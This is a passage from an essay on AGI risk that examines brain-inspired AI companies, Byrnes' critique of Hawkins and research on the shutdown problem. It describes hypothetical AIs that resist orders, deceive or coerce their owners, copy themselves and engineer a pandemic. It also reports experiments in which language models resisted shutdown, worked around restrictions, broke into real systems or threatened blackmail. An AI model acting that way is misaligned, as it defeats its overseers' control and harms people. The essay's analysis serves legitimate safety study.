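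The founders may have done more than sign the letter. George later wrote that Vicarious "contributed to" the letter and the accompanying research document. The version in *AI Magazine*, by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), lists George and Phoenix among its ten authors. But the same ten names come first on the institute's list of signatories, in the same order, so the credit may only reflect their place on that list.

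George also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar in California. It is unclear whether Phoenix did. The principles go further than the letter, because one of them covers "catastrophic or existential risks" and calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is probability multiplied by harm, so if AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 830,000. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could therefore sign in good faith, but the principle would still call for a lot of planning.

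Another principle is that investments in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Vicarious stated on its last website that it had raised over $250 million, but it is not known to have spent any of this on safety research or employed anyone to do it. The lack of a separate safety team is understandable in its first few years, when it had only six people, but harder to excuse later.

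### Phoenix's case for testing

Phoenix told ZDNet that early steam engines had inspired scare stories about machines coming to life and taking over towns. He also said that every new technology has real dangers, giving nuclear power and organic chemistry as examples. He concluded that developers have to test a technology as they build it to make sure it is safe and behaves as they expect.

This is sensible advice for most products, but it works less well for a machine that might act differently once it has more power than it had in the test, because its developers might discover the fault too late. The tests Phoenix described at Vicarious also measured ability. They checked how well the system recognised objects and controlled movements, and whether it could represent everything a person can experience.

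He was in no hurry to add others because he thought the research was too early. According to ZDNet, Vicarious might not launch its first full product until 2031. That could have been a reason to start on safety, since it is best to start early on problems that take decades to solve. Phoenix also expected to license parts of the technology long before 2031, and his partners would have needed safety tests for those parts.

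Phoenix is now a partner at the investment firm 50Y, according to VCDir's *Scott Phoenix*. He is not known to have published a detailed view on extinction, either at Vicarious or since.

### The company's legal form

ZDNet also reported that investors had put $70 million into Vicarious even though it "isn't registered as a for-profit". That description is misleading. The investor Beaconstone VC lists the company as *Vicarious FPC*, and the letters almost certainly stand for "flexible purpose corporation", a legal form that California introduced in 2012 and later renamed the social purpose corporation. Such a company can make profits for its shareholders like any other, but its founding documents must also name a special purpose, such as benefiting society or reducing harm to the environment.

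The form mainly protects directors. If they give up some profit for the special purpose, shareholders will find it harder to sue them successfully. Directors must report to shareholders on how they are pursuing the purpose, which shareholders can change by a two-thirds vote.

The directors of Vicarious could therefore have delayed a dangerous product and defended the decision, but the legal form didn't require them to. Much would depend on how the company worded its purpose. If the purpose was to help humanity by building AGI, for example, the directors could have cited it as a reason to go faster. Vicarious doesn't seem to have publicised the wording. On its last website, the company listed human-level AI as its final goal, after industrial applications and general-purpose robots, and mentioned neither a special purpose nor safety. Whatever the purpose was, it did not bind Alphabet, which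 bought the company in 2022.

### Why Musk invested

The clearest link between Vicarious and fear of AI came from one of its investors, Elon Musk. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*) and had not invested in Vicarious and DeepMind for the return. He mentioned the *Terminator* films and said that there were "some scary outcomes", a remark that Fortune (2017) connects with his investment in DeepMind.

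Investing is an odd way to keep watch on AI companies, because the investor funds the work that worries him and gains little control over it. Google had bought DeepMind five months before the interview, so by then Musk could watch only Vicarious as an investor. As one of its many backers, he could not have stopped its research if he had seen something alarming. His $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, for AI safety research, is better evidence that he wanted to reduce the risk.

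### Dileep George: a machine with common sense

George worked with Hawkins at Numenta before he co-founded Vicarious. Hawkins has a theory of where a machine's goals would come from, but George has written very little on the subject. His fullest statement on risk is a short article for the general public.

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*, George (2016) imagines a robot that is asked to dry up spilled water and goes on to dry up the world's oceans. He thinks a robot clever enough to work out how to do this would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it was a problem. He calls such apocalyptic stories a "hyperbolic misrepresentation of actual risks".

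The robot probably would understand what people meant. But as Sotala argued in reply to a similar objection, understanding this doesn't give a machine a reason to do it, and George doesn't say what would.

Later in the article he makes a better argument, that getting computers to behave "according to common sense and expectation" is a problem researchers must solve before they reach even the first level of real AI. A robot that cannot tell when to stop mopping is useless, so a company has to fix it before anyone will buy it. This is a good reason to expect machines to behave well in the situations their makers test and their customers meet every day, but a weaker one in situations nobody has met before, such as a robot being able to dry up an ocean.

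George made the same assumption when he defined general intelligence in *Dileep George*, an episode of the Modern CTO podcast. He said that intelligent machines would have common sense and know "the right way to behave in new situations". Vicarious was then building robot arms that picked objects out of cluttered bins and packed them in boxes, a job in which the right way to behave is whatever gets the object into the box undamaged. Knowledge of the world doesn't determine which behaviour is right when people disagree about what a machine should do, or when the machine could gain by deceiving them.

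He was also calm because he expected AGI to come slowly and in public. He wrote in 2016 that each step, such as a robot that could treat Ebola patients, would be worth money and attract attention, so companies would share their progress and celebrate it. Vicarious itself was less open. It announced in 2013 that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but ZDNet reported that it did not routinely disclose how far its research had got.

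George still expected slow progress in May 2024, when he was at DeepMind. In an interview titled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024), he argued that AGI would not arrive infinitely fast and that people would notice problems and adapt. But a change that takes several years can still be too fast for governments. George has also given a reason to expect a surprise, by comparing today's large language models to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane was much worse than an airship until it suddenly overtook it. If he is right, most people will ignore brain-inspired AI until it overtakes everything else, and will then have little time to adapt.

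Two of his remarks on the *Modern CTO* podcast are more cautious. He said that the effects of social networks, including manipulation, had appeared only in the previous ten years or so, although the technology behind them had been developing for much longer. He also said he did not want one of Musk's Neuralink brain implants any time soon, because people might have "a great ten years" with one and then get worse. Both points apply to AI, whose harms could also appear only after a long period of development or good results.

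Since February 2026 George has been Head of AI at Astera. In the announcement, McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, said the aim was "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". He wrote that nobody yet knows how to build systems whose goals stay aligned with human values when circumstances change, and he hoped that brain-inspired systems would be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". A machine that thinks like a person could be easier to understand, but it could still be dangerous, as some people are.

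This is McCaleb's account, and George may not agree with all of it. The research McCaleb describes for George's division is on learning continuously, organising memory and working out which actions led to a reward. George's colleague Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla will work on planning over long periods. All of this would make a machine more capable, and a machine needs long-range planning, among other things, before it has a reason to resist being switched off. Astera has committed $1 billion to the whole effort, and McCaleb does not say how much will go to safety.

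### Jürgen Schmidhuber: machines that lose interest in us

George wants AI to remain a tool, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-founded NNAISENSE in Switzerland in 2014, expects it to become our successor. He is best known for the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory that he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997, so his company was closer to deep learning than the other companies were. But he has long argued that AGI also needs machines that invent their own experiments and improve how they learn.

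In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. This doesn't make it a provably Friendly AI, because the proof concerns only whatever reward its owner chose. If the owner rewarded it for making paperclips, every rewrite would come with a proof that it should lead to more paperclips.

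Schmidhuber took a bleaker view than any in Hawkins's book. In *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*, a 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argued that any attempt to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly seems doomed. Once somebody publishes a practical design for a self-improving machine, he reasoned, many people will use it and give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Competition for physical resources will then decide which goals spread.

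He has nevertheless spent years reassuring the public. He mainly argues that intelligent beings are mostly interested in others with similar goals, because they can compete or cooperate with them. Just as children are interested in other children, he says, very capable AIs will be interested in other AIs. He told the *Guardian* in 2017 that they would give us about as much attention as we give ants.

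He also expects them to leave, since most of the available energy and material is in space. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

(*R* ÷ 2*d*)²,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. This comes to roughly one part in 2.2 billion. A machine that wanted as much energy as possible would certainly have to look elsewhere.

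But the machine would start on Earth, and its first factories and rockets would need metals and energy that people also use. If the Earth holds only a tiny share of the resources available to it, the machine would lose very little by leaving that share to us, but it would still gain something by taking it. Its lack of interest in us wouldn't protect us, just as builders' lack of interest in ants doesn't protect the ants under a construction site. Schmidhuber needs some other reason for the machine to leave the Earth alone.

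His theory of curiosity offers a possible reason. In this theory, a machine earns a reward when it finds a pattern that lets it describe what it has observed more briefly. If the description took *L*₁ bits before the machine learned the pattern and takes *L*₂ bits afterwards, the reward is

*L*₁ − *L*₂.

Schmidhuber thinks that curious machines will be fascinated by life and human civilisation because both are full of patterns, and will want to preserve them, at least until the machines understand them completely. At that point *L*₂ stops falling and the reward disappears. People might also suffer before then, because the machines could experiment on them to learn about them, as scientists often do with animals.

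Schmidhuber's calm also comes partly from his values. He sees AI as the next step as the universe develops towards greater complexity. He doesn't expect humans to remain the crown of creation, and he finds it beautiful to be part of something larger. Someone who feels this way could accept much of the extinction argument and be less upset by its conclusion.

Like Rosa, he signed the 2017 letter on autonomous weapons. He opposed the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. In May of that year, he told the *Guardian* that countries with different goals would never all take part, and that they shouldn't stop anyway, because most AI research aims to make people's lives longer, healthier and easier. NNAISENSE worked on AI for industry and is not known to have funded research on catastrophic risk.

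### Gary Marcus: catastrophe without superintelligence

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, supported the pause. He had co-founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014 to develop programs that learn from less data than neural networks need. Uber bought the company at the end of 2016, and Marcus left a few months later. Geometric Intelligence existed too briefly to leave much of a record on safety.

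Marcus had written about the danger earlier, in a 2013 article for the *New Yorker*. He argued that once computers could reprogram and improve themselves, nobody could simply dismiss the risk that they would outwit people in a fight over resources. He was much less worried about existing machines, and in *Rebooting AI* (2019) he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested closing the door as a first defence against a robot attack.

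ChatGPT made Marcus more worried because many more people were now using large language models, and the models could reach much more software. He still considered them a detour on the way to AGI, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a newsletter post from March 2023. But he argued that a mediocre, unreliable AI could do serious harm at that scale, for instance by helping criminals or spreading propaganda. This argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or on a machine having aims of its own.

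The same month, Marcus signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the call for a six-month pause that Rosa rejected. He told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect but that "the spirit is right". The pause did not fit his worry very well, since it covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and would have left the unreliable systems people already had in use. The letter also called for auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research, which fitted his worry better. In May, he told a US Senate committee that AI should go through a safety review before wide release, much as new medicines do.

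He separates extinction from lesser catastrophes. He thinks it would be hard to kill everyone, because people are resourceful and live all over the world, but that a disaster that kills a great many people is much more likely. The distinction is useful, but it does not show which danger deserves more effort. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1 per cent of humanity, and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The first is ten times as likely, but its expected death toll is about 8 million, compared with 83 million for extinction.

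Marcus has worked to persuade governments and the public. In his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argues for regulating AI companies, and most of the measures he proposes would be worth having even if AGI were a long way off.

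## Does intelligence bring goals with it?

Unlike Marcus's worries, the extinction argument depends on machines having goals of their own. Hawkins's best-informed critic on this point is Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says Hawkins first got him interested in neuroscience as a route to AGI. Byrnes was the reader who objected on Numenta's forum in 2020 that Hawkins had overstated Russell's argument. In 2021 he reviewed *A Thousand Brains* and invited the forum to discuss his review in a thread titled *My "Thousand Brains" book review*.

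Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's theory. He thinks that the neocortex, with some helper regions, runs one general learning algorithm, and that engineers might copy it within decades. He also agrees that a model of the world contains no preferences, since nothing in a pure learning algorithm makes friends good and lions bad. But he thinks that a machine built this way could cause human extinction by accident unless researchers first learn to control its motivation, as Enrico Fermi worked out control rods before he built a nuclear reactor. Both men expect engineers to give the machine goals, but they disagree about what happens after that.

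### The Judge

Byrnes starts from Hawkins's story of the hungry animal, in which the neocortex proposes two routes to food and the old brain rejects the one with tigers. He redraws it as a diagram with two boxes, one that proposes plans and another, which he calls the Judge, that rates them as good or bad. Without a Judge, Hawkins's construction robots on Mars would do no work. Byrnes asks what code the engineers should put in the Judge.

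The Judge can't be intelligent in the way the neocortex is. To understand a plan it would need a model of the world, and a model has no preferences, so it would need a second Judge to rate plans. To avoid an endless series of Judges, one of them has to rate plans without understanding them, and Byrnes assumes that it will be a fairly simple program written by people. One reader suggested using a neural network trained to recognise good plans. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know how anyone would train it. Engineers could train the network on 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it, but the network would also have to correctly rate plans unlike any of those examples.

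A simple Judge also has to handle long plans. Suppose a robot building a colony on Mars needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant the robot doesn't have. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ideas even though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes thinks the Judge can do this by memorising. It starts out rating a finished colony as good. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine leading to a colony, the Judge records that the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. The gear and then the lubricant get good ratings in the same way. He believes the human brain does something like this, partly in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the neocortex that help select actions.

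Engineers who train machines by reward use a similar method, called temporal-difference learning. In its simplest form, the machine stores a value *V*(*s*) for each situation *s* and keeps nudging it towards

*r* + *V*(*s*′),

where *r* is the reward it has just received and *s*′ is the situation that came next. If the colony is worth 100 and an oxygen machine reliably leads to one, the value of having an oxygen machine climbs towards 100. The values of the gear and the lubricant then climb after it. The robot ends up strongly attracted to lubricant, although no engineer ever mentioned it.

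### How the ratings go wrong

Byrnes describes two ways for such a machine to end up with a bad goal. In the first, outer misalignment, the rule in the Judge fails to capture what people want. He imagines a company that makes a machine its chief executive and, under threat of a shareholder lawsuit, programs the Judge to rate only a higher share price as good. The machine makes good decisions for a year or two while working out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. To stop anyone from undoing this, it copies itself around the internet and hires freelancers who unknowingly help it engineer a pandemic.

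Byrnes expects readers to object that share price is an obviously bad goal, and asks them to write a better one in code. Because the Judge doesn't understand the world, any rule in it will only roughly approximate what its makers want, and a capable planner may find where the approximation fails. The argument is convincing up to the hacking, but the pandemic also requires a machine able to defeat everyone who would try to stop it.

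A forum member objected that the FBI and the Defense Department would have AGIs too and would treat the rogue executive as a threat. Byrnes asked him what code he would put in the FBI's Judge. He first proposed rewarding the machine for each rogue AI it caught, but admitted that this had the same problem as the share price. The machine could release rogue AIs to catch them. He then suggested copying animals, which have many reward signals that are hard to fool all at once. Lawsuits against the company, for instance, could count against the executive. Using many signals would make cheating harder, but a machine could still reduce lawsuits by intimidating people who might sue.

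In inner misalignment, the rule may be fine, but the values that the Judge has memorised come to differ from it. A robot might go on hoarding lubricant after the colony has switched to machines that don't need any. Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example. A section of Hawkins's book explains how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins thinks it should. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan to thwart his own old brain but can't see what might go wrong when engineers put a similar system in a machine. This is the best point in the review because it relies only on Hawkins's account of people.

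The old brain does win some of these contests, such as when it forces someone holding their breath to breathe. Hawkins's safety rules are meant to work in a similar way, and Byrnes considers how they would apply to self-replication, the danger Hawkins fears most. Engineers could add a module that detects when the machine is copying its own source code and blocks it. Byrnes supports this, especially while the machine is still learning and might copy itself by accident. But the module has to be simple for the same reason as the Judge, and a cleverer machine with a reason to copy itself will look for a way around it. He concludes that the module will be reliable only if the machine wants it to work, which again requires the engineers to design the Judge correctly.

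### The robot and the coffee

Hawkins says a machine would ignore later instructions only if somebody designed it to. Byrnes answers with an example from Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and its owner decides she wants tea instead.

1. The robot sees its owner coming and predicts that she will ask for tea.
2. Its model of the world predicts that, if it hears her, it will start to want tea and will never fetch the coffee.
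3. The Judge rates this future. The new order hasn't arrived, so the Judge still cares only about coffee, and it gives a low rating.
4. The model proposes switching off the microphone and then fetching the coffee.
5. The Judge gives this plan a high rating, and the robot carries it out.

Hawkins's answer to Russell was that he would say OK if someone asked him to stop, and that a machine would too. That describes what happens after the new order arrives. Byrnes agrees that a robot with a new goal will pursue it, but the coffee robot acts while it still has the old one, even though nobody designed it to disobey. He compares it to a novelist who is halfway through a masterpiece and refuses brain surgery that would remove the desire to write. The novelist wouldn't miss the desire afterwards, but that is no reason to agree to the operation now.

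Still, people and animals often stop when asked. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it on request. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing unconditional preferences from conditional ones. The dog would rather eat the thing, but he prefers to drop it if someone asks him to. A robot could likewise prefer coffee if nobody objects and tea if its owner asks for it, so it would gain nothing by switching off its microphone.

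Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley with much the same result as the off-switch inequality given earlier. Under its assumptions, a machine that prefers to keep running will interfere with its off button even if this only makes someone less likely to press it. The coffee robot has the same reason to avoid hearing the new order. If fetching coffee is worth 1 to it, fetching tea is worth 0, and switching off the microphone lowers the chance of hearing the order from 0.9 to 0.1, the robot gains 0.8 on average by switching it off.

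The theorem assumes that the machine's goal depends only on outcomes, not on whether the machine interfered to bring them about. Engineers could try to add a penalty for interfering. They could also give the machine a goal that a new order doesn't threaten, such as doing whatever its owner last asked. So somebody could build the machine Hawkins describes, but he is wrong to treat it as the default, since the most obvious way to program a coffee robot produces a different machine.

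### Teaching a robot to please its owner

A member of the forum thought Byrnes had set up the coffee example wrongly. He said the robot should get a reward only for pleasing its owner, not for making coffee, so that its real goal stays the same when she changes her mind. Byrnes agreed that "do whatever my owner wants" is a good goal and said knowing how to install it would be a giant leap forward.

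Another member assumed the owner could reward and punish the robot. Byrnes imagined a remote control with a "good" button and listed what the robot might learn from it.

| What the robot comes to value | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Its owner approving and pressing the button | Deceive her when it won't get caught |
| Its owner pressing the button | Force her to press it |
| The button going down | Kill her and press it |

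These all happen together during training, so the robot's good behaviour doesn't show which one it has learned. Byrnes thought the button was promising only if researchers also learned to look inside the robot and check. Sotala had the same difficulty with the concepts of a machine raised kindly.

In the 2020 discussion, a forum commenter had defended Hawkins differently, arguing that a machine isn't really intelligent unless it has a broad model of the world, and that a machine with such a model would have many temporary goals and never a single overriding one. He wrote that a coffee fetcher that stumbles over the baby is not an AGI. He was right that an AGI would know about babies, but a broad model can also serve a single goal. Byrnes pointed out that someone who cared only about understanding the brain and building intelligent machines would still have to learn about venture capital,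 management and nutrition.

Thorstad makes a stronger version of the forum member's point without relying on the world model. Staying switched on may help with one of a machine's goals and still conflict with the rest. If the machine also cares about what people want, resisting them could do its goals more harm than good. A catastrophe would also set back many goals. So nobody can conclude that a machine will resist shutdown unless they know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. This is a gap in the extinction argument, but it doesn't help Hawkins much, because a machine's knowledge of the world doesn't determine those weights.

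Byrnes also gives reasons why a machine might end up with one dominant goal. A programmer with a single target can easily measure progress, and up to a point a single-minded machine is the best way to reach that target. A machine that could edit its connections might also narrow its own goals. Byrnes says, for example, that he resolves to stop eating pork whenever he reads about the crates in which farmers keep pregnant sows, but the resolve fades. If he had a machine that could rewire his brain, he might make the resolve permanent while he still felt it, or he might see where this was leading and throw the machine away.

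### Intelligence without a Judge

One way to avoid all this would be to build the map without the Judge. A forum member imagined a slice of artificial neocortex in a dish that predicts, when asked, whether it will rain next month. It has no drives, and the person asking decides what to do with the answer. Another member doubted this would work, because answering is an action, and something has to make the system answer at all and choose one answer over another.

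Byrnes had once been keen on this kind of machine, but by 2021 he had three doubts. He thought it would be less safe than he had first believed. He expected people not to settle for it, since they want robots that do things. He also doubted it could become very capable. A system that learns only by prediction keeps the ideas that come true. But "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the arm is connected, so prediction alone can't teach the system when moving it is a good idea. Nor can it teach the system which way of thinking to use. People solve hard problems by learning when to break them into parts and when to give up on a dead end, and Byrnes thinks they learn these habits because they bring good results.

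He admitted he might be wrong and didn't want to discourage others from trying. If he is right about the map's abilities, Hawkins's argument loses much of its value, because the map would be harmless but not intelligent enough to do the work people want from AGI.

### Old brain and new brain

Hawkins's argument also depends on dividing the brain into an old part with drives and a new part without them, a division many neuroscientists reject. Birds and reptiles have a region called the pallium that is closely related to the neocortex, so the neocortex is less new than its name suggests. The researcher Tegan McCaslin found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with the same number of neurons in these regions. The human cerebellum and thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old, also expanded greatly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Thinking involves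 the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the hippocampus as well as the neocortex.

The age of these brain regions has no bearing on the risk. The neocortex could have evolved much earlier and still have no goals. The important objection is that the regions work together, because this affects whether engineers can copy the brain's ability to think without also copying its goals.

Byrnes thinks that Hawkins is "correct in spirit", but divides the brain differently, according to how each region gets its knowledge. One part learns from scratch, so it is useless at birth and becomes more helpful with experience. It includes the neocortex, hippocampus, amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The hypothalamus and brainstem are outside this part and provide the inborn signals that steer what it learns.

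This version is easier to defend but less reassuring. Hawkins gives the amygdala as an example of an old organ that engineers could leave out, but Byrnes counts it as part of the learning system. He also includes part of the basal ganglia, where he thinks the brain stores learned desires. When someone wants to get out of debt, he says, the neocortex stores what debt is, and the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, stores the desire to get out of it. An engineer who copied the whole learning system would therefore copy the machinery for acquiring desires and leave out only the inborn signals that start it off.

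One reader of the review, who had studied neuroscience for several years, went further. He described the brain as thousands of loops that run from a patch of neocortex through the basal ganglia, hindbrain and cerebellum and back again, and he couldn't see how anyone would safely separate the neocortex from the rest. Published work also gives goals a more central place than Hawkins does. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) presents a computational theory in which much of thinking starts with a goal. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes an ancient goal system in which several regions below the neocortex work together with it. Hawkins has more reason than most to take these accounts seriously because he proposes to copy the brain, although they describe how animals think and a machine might not have to think the same way.

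Byrnes also points out that nobody understands how the neocortex and the old brain together make people want to be popular. The neocortex can work out whether a person is popular but, on Hawkins's theory, doesn't produce the desire to be. That desire comes from the old brain, which is too simple to work out who is popular, so the two must communicate somehow. A reader suggested that the old brain might recognise a few basic events, such as a smile or a shout, and that the neocortex builds more complicated desires on top of them. Whoever designs a Judge for a brain-like machine will face the same problem. Evolution solved it, so it can be solved, but many people do terrible things to become popular, which suggests that copying evolution's solution would not be enough.

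### Goals in Monty

The Thousand Brains Project has built a working system, Monty, so readers can check where its goals come from. Monty is named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it on 77 simulated household objects, such as mugs and soup cans. It recognised 98.6 per cent of them in positions it had learned and 93 per cent at new angles.

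Monty has goals in a narrow sense. A "goal state" in these experiments is a position and orientation for a sensor to move to. Each learning module, the software equivalent of a cortical column, contains a goal-state generator that uses the module's models to propose one. If a module thinks it is probably touching a mug but might be touching a soup can, it lines up its models of the two objects. For each point *xᵢ* on the mug, it finds the distance to the nearest point *yⱼ* on the can, and it then picks the point for which this distance is largest:

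max over *i* of (min over *j* of |*xᵢ* − *yⱼ*|).

The answer is a point on the handle, because a can has nothing near there. The module sends a request to move the sensor there. If several modules send different requests, the motor system carries out the one with the highest confidence, which depends on how much evidence the requesting module has for its best guess.

This partly supports Hawkins. Monty learns its models without any reward, and it looks at handles only because its programmers wrote a rule for telling objects apart. Nothing in the published experiments suggests that it has acquired its own aim. The project's plans for harder tasks also start from something outside the learned models. Clay and colleagues' example of a system that makes coffee begins with an innate requirement.

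But the sub-goals come from the part that Hawkins compares to a map. For example, no programmer told Monty to visit the handle of a mug. In a reply on the project's forum, *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a contributor explains that every learning module can generate goal states and that no single brain region is responsible for them. To make coffee, the system would use, in turn, modules for planning a day, the kitchen's layout, coffee machines and power buttons. He speculates that the goal-state generator corresponds to layer 5 of a cortical column, which would place it in the neocortex.

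Instrumental convergence is a claim about sub-goals. A future Monty with a long task and a good model of its own power button could generate the sub-goal of protecting the button by the same process that now generates the sub-goal of looking at a handle. The present system can't do this, because it has no model of a button that switches it off and its sub-goals are only sensor positions. It also has nothing like a full Judge. Its confidence score measures a module's certainty about what it is sensing, which works for recognising mugs but can't distinguish a good plan from a harmful one. Leadholm and colleagues left the use of reward to future research, so the project has not yet reached the part of the design that worries Byrnes.

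### AI systems that don't stop

Companies have already built other machines that pursue goals, and some of them have ignored instructions to stop. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, on thirteen of the leading language models of the time. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running it again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

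The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task lowered its resistance to 67 per cent. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

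Thorstad doesn't find this very alarming. Shutting down only interrupted a task the models had been told to finish, no serious harm was at stake, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A machine that wanted to survive should have resisted most in that case. The models were probably trying to finish the maths, as the coffee robot tries to fetch the coffee, and they stopped once the instructions made clear that nobody wanted them to finish.

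Similar behaviour has happened outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its Claude models acting on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the detailed cases came from ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the cases.

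Tests of hacking ability produced more serious incidents. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

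Such behaviour was much rarer in Anthropic's own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, and a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as severe. The two figures aren't comparable, because in many of those transcripts Claude had no internet access and so couldn't have broken into real systems. In the four cases, Anthropic had also wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. BTW Media reports that Anthropic found no evidence that a model had pursued an independent goal in the incidents it disclosed in July 2026.

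Tests may also make models look worse than they are in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and its results got worse if the stated purpose was wrong. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore fail it without being equally unsafe elsewhere.

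### From language models to brain-like machines

In a 2025 test, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this apparent survival drive to internet text about evil, self-preserving AI, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. The result may not apply to a machine that learned about the world by touching cups, because it would not have read those stories unless somebody had taught it to read.

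Persistence is more relevant to Hawkins's machines. It requires only a task, an obstacle and a model good enough to get around it. Anthropic in effect separates persistence from what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions. Hawkins could say that persistent models have no motivation of their own, and he may be right, but the coffee robot has none either, since its only goal is the one its owner gave it.

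The incidents therefore count against his claim that machines cross limits only when somebody designs them to, because Anthropic was trying to make Claude respect limits. They don't count against his claim that a bare model of the world is harmless, because developers train language models to complete tasks, which gives the models something like a Judge. The incidents also don't show that a brain-like machine would be as persistent as Claude was, since its engineers might build a better Judge.

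### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could test whether intelligence brings goals with it by building three versions of a brain-like machine with the same learned model of the world. The model would have to include the machine's operator, microphone and off switch. None of the versions would learn from human text, so none could copy stories about rebellious robots. An operator would then give each machine a clear order to stop, which the machine could predict and avoid hearing.

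| Version | Hawkins's likely prediction | Byrnes's likely prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | It does nothing to avoid the order | The same |
| One fixed task | It stops when asked | It avoids the order if that helps with the task |
| Do what the operator wants | It stops when asked | It stops only if training gave it exactly that goal |

The machine with a fixed task would be the most informative. If it kept listening without having been trained to, even when it could foresee the order and easily avoid it, Hawkins would have good evidence that such machines obey naturally. If it switched off its microphone, he would have to accept that an ordinary goal can lead a machine to disobey without any engineer intending it.

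Monty is far too simple for this test today, although the project's prototype link to a physics simulator would be a reasonable place to start. A weak machine would probably pass no matter who is right, because it couldn't foresee the order or understand that its goal was about to change, so researchers would have to repeat the test as the machines improved.

Researchers could also test whether the version with no goal solves hard problems as well as the versions that learn from reward. If it does, Byrnes is wrong that capable thinking needs a Judge, and people could have Hawkins's map without the dangers that a Judge brings. They would still have to resist the temptation to add a goal for uses such as the robots Hawkins wants to send to Mars.

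## Can safety be learned by building and teaching early systems?

Goertzel has wanted to settle questions about AGI safety by experiment since at least 2010. He thought people would find out what makes an AGI safe only by building weak ones and studying them, while Yudkowsky's circle held that nobody should build an AGI before someone had designed a safe one. GoodAI largely agreed with Goertzel, and planned to teach its machines values as it built them.

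### The four-step plan

In his 2010 post on the IEET site, Goertzel proposed four steps:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, scientists' helpers and robot butlers.
2. Study their ethics by experiment, as well as their thinking.
3. Use the results to develop a theory of intelligence and ethics in AGIs.
4. Decide together, as humanity, what to do next.

For the last step, he listed three options: going ahead with a superhuman AI, pausing because of the risks, or building an AGI Nanny. He wrote that whatever people chose, they would know far more than they did in 2010.

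Engineers have often learned safety from the failures of early systems. They made boilers safe partly by studying the ones that burst. But a burst boiler killed only the people near it, and Goertzel's plan also requires early failures to be small.

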